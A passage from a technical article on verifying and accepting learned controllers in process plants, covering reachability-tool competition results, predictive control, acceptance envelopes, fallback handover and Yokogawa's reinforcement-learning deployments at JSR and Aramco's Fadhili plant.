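| Sample | Range of possible errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 | −2.5 to −1 |
| 2 | −0.5 to 1.75 |
| 3 | −0.625 to 0.5 |

At sample 3 every possible error is inside the low-gain band, where the error halves at each later sample. Four lines therefore cover every step from 2 to 3 points, at every sample.

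For larger problems, the tools calculate a set that is somewhat too big. A crude tool might treat the error and the output as independent. Given an error between 2 and 3 and an output between 3 and 5.5, it would calculate that the next error is between −3.5 and 0. One sample later, its range would be −3.5 to 6.75. The range keeps growing although the real errors shrink, so the tool can't prove that they do. Better tools keep track of how the output depends on the error, or split the starting set into small pieces and analyse each one.

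#### What the tools can handle

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four reachability tools on 12 problems. The user supplies the plant's equations, a feedforward network, the time between control updates, a range for each starting state, and a requirement with a time limit. The tools accept networks with common activation functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

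The networks are small, with at most a thousand units, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. A level controller with four inputs and two layers of 64 units is well within these limits. Hartmann and colleagues' levitation controller exceeds them because it has far more inputs, and it is also recurrent. The problems involve vehicles, pendulums, aircraft and spacecraft, so they give no direct evidence about tanks or reactors.

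| Problem | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 12 states | Reach a narrow altitude band and stay there, within 5 seconds | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
| Double pendulum with the "less robust" controller, 4 states | Stay within limits for 1 second | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes; CORA could not |
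| Cart and pole, 4 states | Be almost still from 8 to 10 seconds | CORA proved it for starting ranges 40% as wide as specified |
| Spacecraft docking, 4 states | Keep to a speed limit for 40 seconds | No tool proved it |

The quadrotor problem is the closest to setpoint control, and its result depended heavily on the choice of tool. JuliaReach succeeded only after the researchers made the starting ranges 100 times narrower. For the cart and pole, cutting each of four ranges to 40% of its width leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control updates make that problem hard, because each update adds some error to the calculated set. A process controller that updates once a second for hours could face the same difficulty, although a proof that the loop has entered a stable region would let the calculation stop early.

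When a tool can't prove that a controller meets a requirement, the controller may still be safe. Simulations of the docking problem, for example, looked stable. A tool can also find a violation, which proves that the controller doesn't meet the requirement. Three tools found one for a simple aircraft controller in 2 to 7 seconds.

The way a controller is trained can make a proof about it easier. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, the competition included one controller trained on single states and another trained on small sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. An engineer who intends to rely on a proof should therefore plan for it before training the controller.

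Progress seems to have slowed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reports better verification results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times. In 2026, the four tools could prove essentially the same things as in 2025, though JuliaReach was several times faster on some problems. Verification of single networks has advanced further. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, connects one such verifier with control, and CROWN-Reach extends the same verifier to whole control loops.

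### Predictive control as an alternative

Model predictive control can also have a piecewise linear law, but its regions come from a stated model and stated limits. On the example tank, suppose the controller looks one sample ahead and minimises the square of the next error plus the square of the inflow:

(e − u)² + u²

The minimum is at u = 0.5e. If the valve limits u to between −10 and +10, the law has three linear regions, with a gain of 0.5 for errors between −20 and +20 points and a constant output on either side of that range. The borders follow from the valve's limits, so the engineer knows where they are before running a test. Nobody chooses the linear regions of a trained network, which result from its weights.

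A longer forecast or more limits produce more regions, but stability can still be proved in general by using the optimal cost as the Lyapunov function. Suppose every plan must end with the plant at rest at the setpoint. After one sample, the controller could continue the old plan, whose remaining cost is lower by the cost of that sample. A new optimal plan has the same cost or less, so the optimal cost keeps falling. The proof requires an accurate model and an initial plan that satisfies the limits.

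Predictive control requires a model and a calculation at every sample, which can be slow for a nonlinear plant. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a way to avoid this calculation. The engineer designs the predictive controller to tolerate a certain error in its own output, then trains a network to imitate it. If the network's error stays within that bound, the controller's guarantees on stability and limits also hold for the network. With random disturbances, the guarantees are probabilistic.

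Suppose the network's output in the tank example is always within 0.2 points of 0.5e. Each sample then halves the error and adds at most 0.2 points, so the level ends up within 0.4 points of the setpoint. The engineer has to prove the 0.2-point bound for every state in the range, not just test it at some of them.

### The tests that remain

All these guarantees depend on a plant model, so the remaining tests mostly have to check the model. This is often less work than testing the policy. The tank model, for example, has only one valve gain and a few limits.

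A proof about a controller applies only to the update timing that the engineer modelled, a detail that can look minor. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement when it updated its output every 0.05 seconds. The analysis with the fourth tool, immrax, used continuous updates and showed that the same controller failed.

| What the guarantee assumes | How to test it |
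|---|---|
| The plant is nearly linear (fixed PID gains) | Step tests at several valve openings, including some near the limits |
| The observer matches the plant (Youla-REN) | Change the setpoint under a steady load and record the surprises, which should stay within the noise |
| The plant's equations are accurate (reachability) | Compare recorded runs with the calculated set |
| The sample time and delays are correct | Measure the time from sensor reading to valve movement on the real hardware |
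| The loop starts within the stated range | Compare the range with plant records, including start-ups and failures |
| The network on the plant is the one in the proof | Compare the stored weights, then feed both the same inputs and compare the outputs |

Some of these tests are very sensitive. If the tank's valve delivers 20% more than the observer's model predicts, a 4 cm setpoint step produces a prediction error of 0.4 cm at the next sample, even though the level may respond well. A single run that leaves the calculated set proves that the model, its error bounds or the software is wrong. Runs that stay within the set support the model only under the conditions tried.

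The engineer still needs ordinary step tests to judge performance, because a stability proof puts no useful limit on overshoot or settling time unless the requirement includes one. A stable loop can still hold the level 18 cm too high.

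## Writing acceptance limits from local evidence

An acceptance statement sets out the conditions under which a plant's staff may run a controller, and the evidence for those limits. For the example policy, "the controller is stable" would be a bad acceptance statement, because an operator who relied on it would have no reason to avoid the 4-point step to 60% that makes the level oscillate forever.

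A better statement needs the local test record plus some runs that cover moves between operating points. Suppose the engineer has done 299 random runs in a simulator and 59 on the plant, all without a failure. The statement could then read:

> The site accepts version 7 of the level controller, with random variation off and one update every ten seconds, for setpoints from 40% to 60%. The setpoint may change by at most 0.1 points per sample, and the draw may differ from normal by at most 0.3 points per sample. Each run combined a setpoint move with a sudden change of draw, both chosen uniformly at random within these limits. The error stayed below 2 points in all 299 simulated runs and all 59 plant runs. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of such runs would fail in the simulator and fewer than 5% on the plant. In separate plant tests at 60% and normal draw, the level settled after sudden steps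 of 1, 2 and 3 points, up and down, but oscillated indefinitely after a 4-point step. The site makes no claim about other conditions.

The limits in the first two sentences define the tested envelope, the conditions for which there is evidence that the controller behaves acceptably. Operators are not allowed to make the sudden steps. The statement includes them to show how much margin remains if the software that slows setpoint changes fails.

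The limits on setpoint speed and draw have to come from tests that combine the two. While the policy's gain is 0.5, the error approaches twice the sum of the setpoint speed and the extra draw. The accepted limits therefore allow an error of 2 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.8 points, which is inside the low-gain band at 60%. A setpoint speed of 0.4 or an extra draw of 0.4 alone would also give 0.8 points, but both together would push the error out of that band.

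### Enforcing the limits

Software between the operator and the controller can enforce the setpoint limits by rejecting any setpoint outside 40% to 60% and turning every accepted change into a ramp of 0.1 points per sample. A second program compares the policy's inputs and the plant's condition with the envelope at every sample and switches to a conventional controller if any value is outside it.

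The program has to check the draw as well as the level and setpoint, because at 60% an extra draw of 0.8 points per sample keeps the error from ever settling but never takes it to the 2-point limit. Without a flow meter, the program can estimate the draw from the valve opening and the change in level. With a recurrent policy, the hidden state can be untested even when the readings are familiar, so the engineer may have to limit the recent history as well.

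Another option is to restrict what the policy can change. Yokogawa's product page *AI Control Learning Service* describes a mode in which the learned controller adjusts a PID loop's setpoint instead of moving the valve directly. Fixed limits on the setpoint then restrict the policy, and the PID loop keeps working if staff switch the policy off.

### Testing the handover

A handover between controllers is nonlinear because the control formula changes abruptly. The system can respond badly when one controller replaces another, even if each works well on its own.

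Suppose the fallback is a proportional-integral controller, u = 0.5e + 0.1 × (accumulated error). The policy is holding 60% with an extra draw of 0.3, which leaves a steady error of 0.6 points. If the idle fallback keeps accumulating this error, the total reaches 60 after 100 samples, and the integral term alone would add 6 points of inflow per sample. A short burst of draw then pushes the error to 2.1 points and triggers the handover. The fallback outputs 7.05, the error goes from 2.1 to −4.65 in one sample, and the level keeps rising.

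The usual remedy is to reset the accumulated error at the switch so that the fallback's first output equals the policy's last one. Here that output was 0.3, and the error falls below 1 point within six samples.

The software also needs a rule for switching back to the policy. The policy leaves an offset of 0.6 points and the fallback removes it, so a draw that hovers around its limit would move the level back and forth with every switch. The software can avoid this by, for example, waiting until the draw has stayed below 0.2 for 50 samples.

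The engineer should trigger the handover at every limit, in both directions, during a setpoint ramp and with a failed sensor. The fallback also needs its own evidence for conditions outside the envelope, since it will run there.

### Changes that void the evidence

Retraining invalidates all the evidence, because new weights can change the gain at any state, including states far from those in the new training data. Other changes can invalidate just as much of it, even if the weights stay the same.

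| Change | Possible effect on the example tank | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Any retraining | Different gain anywhere | All tests |
| Level and setpoint rescaled from a 5 m range to a 4 m range | A 3 m setpoint now reads 75% instead of 60%, and the low-gain band there shrinks from 5 cm to 1 cm either side | All tests, unless software restores the old scaling exactly |
| New valve that passes a third more flow | A 2-point step to 60%, which used to settle, oscillates indefinitely | Plant tests, and simulator runs with the new valve |
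| One extra sample of delay | The same 2-point step leads to swings of more than 10 points | Plant tests, and simulator runs with the delay |
| New feed or production schedule | Conditions that were rare in the random runs become common | Random runs with the new mix of conditions |
| Fallback retuned | Different response after a handover | Handover tests |

An engineer can feed recorded inputs to the old and new versions of a policy, compare the outputs, and test first where they differ. Identical outputs don't show that the two versions agree on inputs outside the recording.

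### The JSR distillation column

Yokogawa (2022) announced that a learned controller had run a distillation column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, at a Japanese chemical plant then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had set two of its valves by hand because neither PID nor more advanced conventional control had worked on them.

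The companies introduced the controller in stages. They trained it in a simulator built from the plant's design data, then checked its choices against past operating records, including records of problems, and against live data. According to Yokogawa's later case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered its recommended valve settings by hand before it took direct control. The plant kept its interlocks, which automatically protect against unsafe operation, and the companies planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

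Staff told Yokogawa that they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. Since no conventional controller had worked on these valves, that presumably meant an operator would control them manually. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A written envelope gives operators a rule for when to stop it.

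Thirty-five days is modest evidence. Even if failures occur at a constant rate, 840 hours without one rules out only rates above about one failure per 280 hours, at 95% confidence. The run also covered only a single winter.

Yokogawa (2023) reported almost a year of operation without problems, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. This is much better evidence about the effects of weather. In the same announcement, Yokogawa also claimed that the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but the case study describes a new version that entered service in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. In that case, most of the year's record comes from a newer version than the one used in the 35-day run.

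The case study also describes a model that works within 5% either side of the target level, a range the staff hope to narrow to about 2%. This is a useful performance figure, but an acceptance statement would also need the sizes of the disturbances and setpoint changes behind it, which the companies have not published.

### What the algorithm's own tests covered

The column's controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP is a kernel method, not a neural network. It evaluates an action by comparing the present state with sample states from training and giving the most similar ones the most weight. The policy is still nonlinear, so a few step tests provide no more information about it than about a neural network.

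*Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) used a simulated chemical plant, as did the follow-up by Zhu, Cui and colleagues, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020). The follow-up's version of the algorithm learned a stable policy that performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller.

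*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) reports using an earlier form of the algorithm, without the "factorial" part, to control the level in the lowest of three real, connected tanks. Every two seconds, the policy changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. A small change in level therefore either leaves the action unchanged or changes it by at least one percentage point, so the policy cannot satisfy superposition.

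Takami and colleagues trained the policy ten times with one reading of the six sensors per action and ten times with four readings. The target was always 30%, and every run began with the lowest tank empty.

| Controller | Time to settle within 5% of the target | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| Learned, one reading per action | Did not settle | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
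| Learned, four readings per action | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The better learned policy settled in less than half the time the PID controller took, but on average it held the level 1.36 points too high. The difference in performance between the two learned policies is a good reason to treat the choice of inputs as part of the controller's version. The rig has a second water path for creating disturbances, but the paper reports no disturbance test. An acceptance statement based on this experiment could therefore cover little more than filling an empty tank to 30% and holding it there.

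### Untrained scenarios at Fadhili

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several FKDPP agents were controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit cleans natural gas with a solvent called amine. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases, with the existing control system's safety functions in place. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, ran more steadily, and needed fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* reports only the same figures.

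The claim about untrained scenarios appears in several versions. In a casebook, METI, Japan's industry ministry, credits the JSR controller with handling situations outside past experience. The ministry then explains that the controller learned in a simulator. A simulator can produce conditions that the plant has never recorded, so the controller may have trained on situations that are new to the plant. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle new situations "to a certain extent". Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* omits that qualification and claims that the agents can adapt to scenarios not explicitly included in training.

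Testing the claim requires knowing the range of conditions used in training and how the controller behaved outside that range. The companies have published neither for Fadhili. Stable operation in changing weather doesn't settle the question, because the simulator may have included that weather. Lower steam use doesn't settle it either, because it is an average over normal operation. The nearest thing to evidence is that the JSR model reportedly kept working after plant modifications, but Yokogawa doesn't describe the modifications or how much they changed the plant's response.

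The published evidence supports only the claim that these controllers have run usefully in two plants with conventional protection around them. The companies may well have detailed test records that a press release would not include. Yokogawa is more cautious on its product page, where it warns that performance varies with the equipment and the quality of the data.

### Official guidance

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) provides official guidance for petroleum and chemical plants in Japan. According to Yokogawa's case study, the manager who proposed the JSR trial and his main contact at JSR had served together on the committee that wrote METI's guidelines on this subject. They knew the subject well, but the trial was not an independent test of the guidance.

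FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster agency, has published practical examples, including software that predicts pipe wall thickness. In the recommended arrangement, a rule-based monitor checks the learned component, fixed logic can overwrite that component's output, and interlocks and alarms work independently of it. A range check with a conventional fallback applies the same idea to a level controller.

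The *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management*, from the Japanese research institute AIST, has separate sections on the coverage of problem cases, the coverage of datasets and the stability of the trained model. Judging coverage requires a defined range, so in practice an engineer who follows the guide has to define an operating range.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) deals with AI in safety functions. Its listed uses include defining acceptance criteria for AI models, designing supervisory safety systems, and planning virtual and physical tests. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a buyer who wants a defined operating range should write one into the purchase contract.
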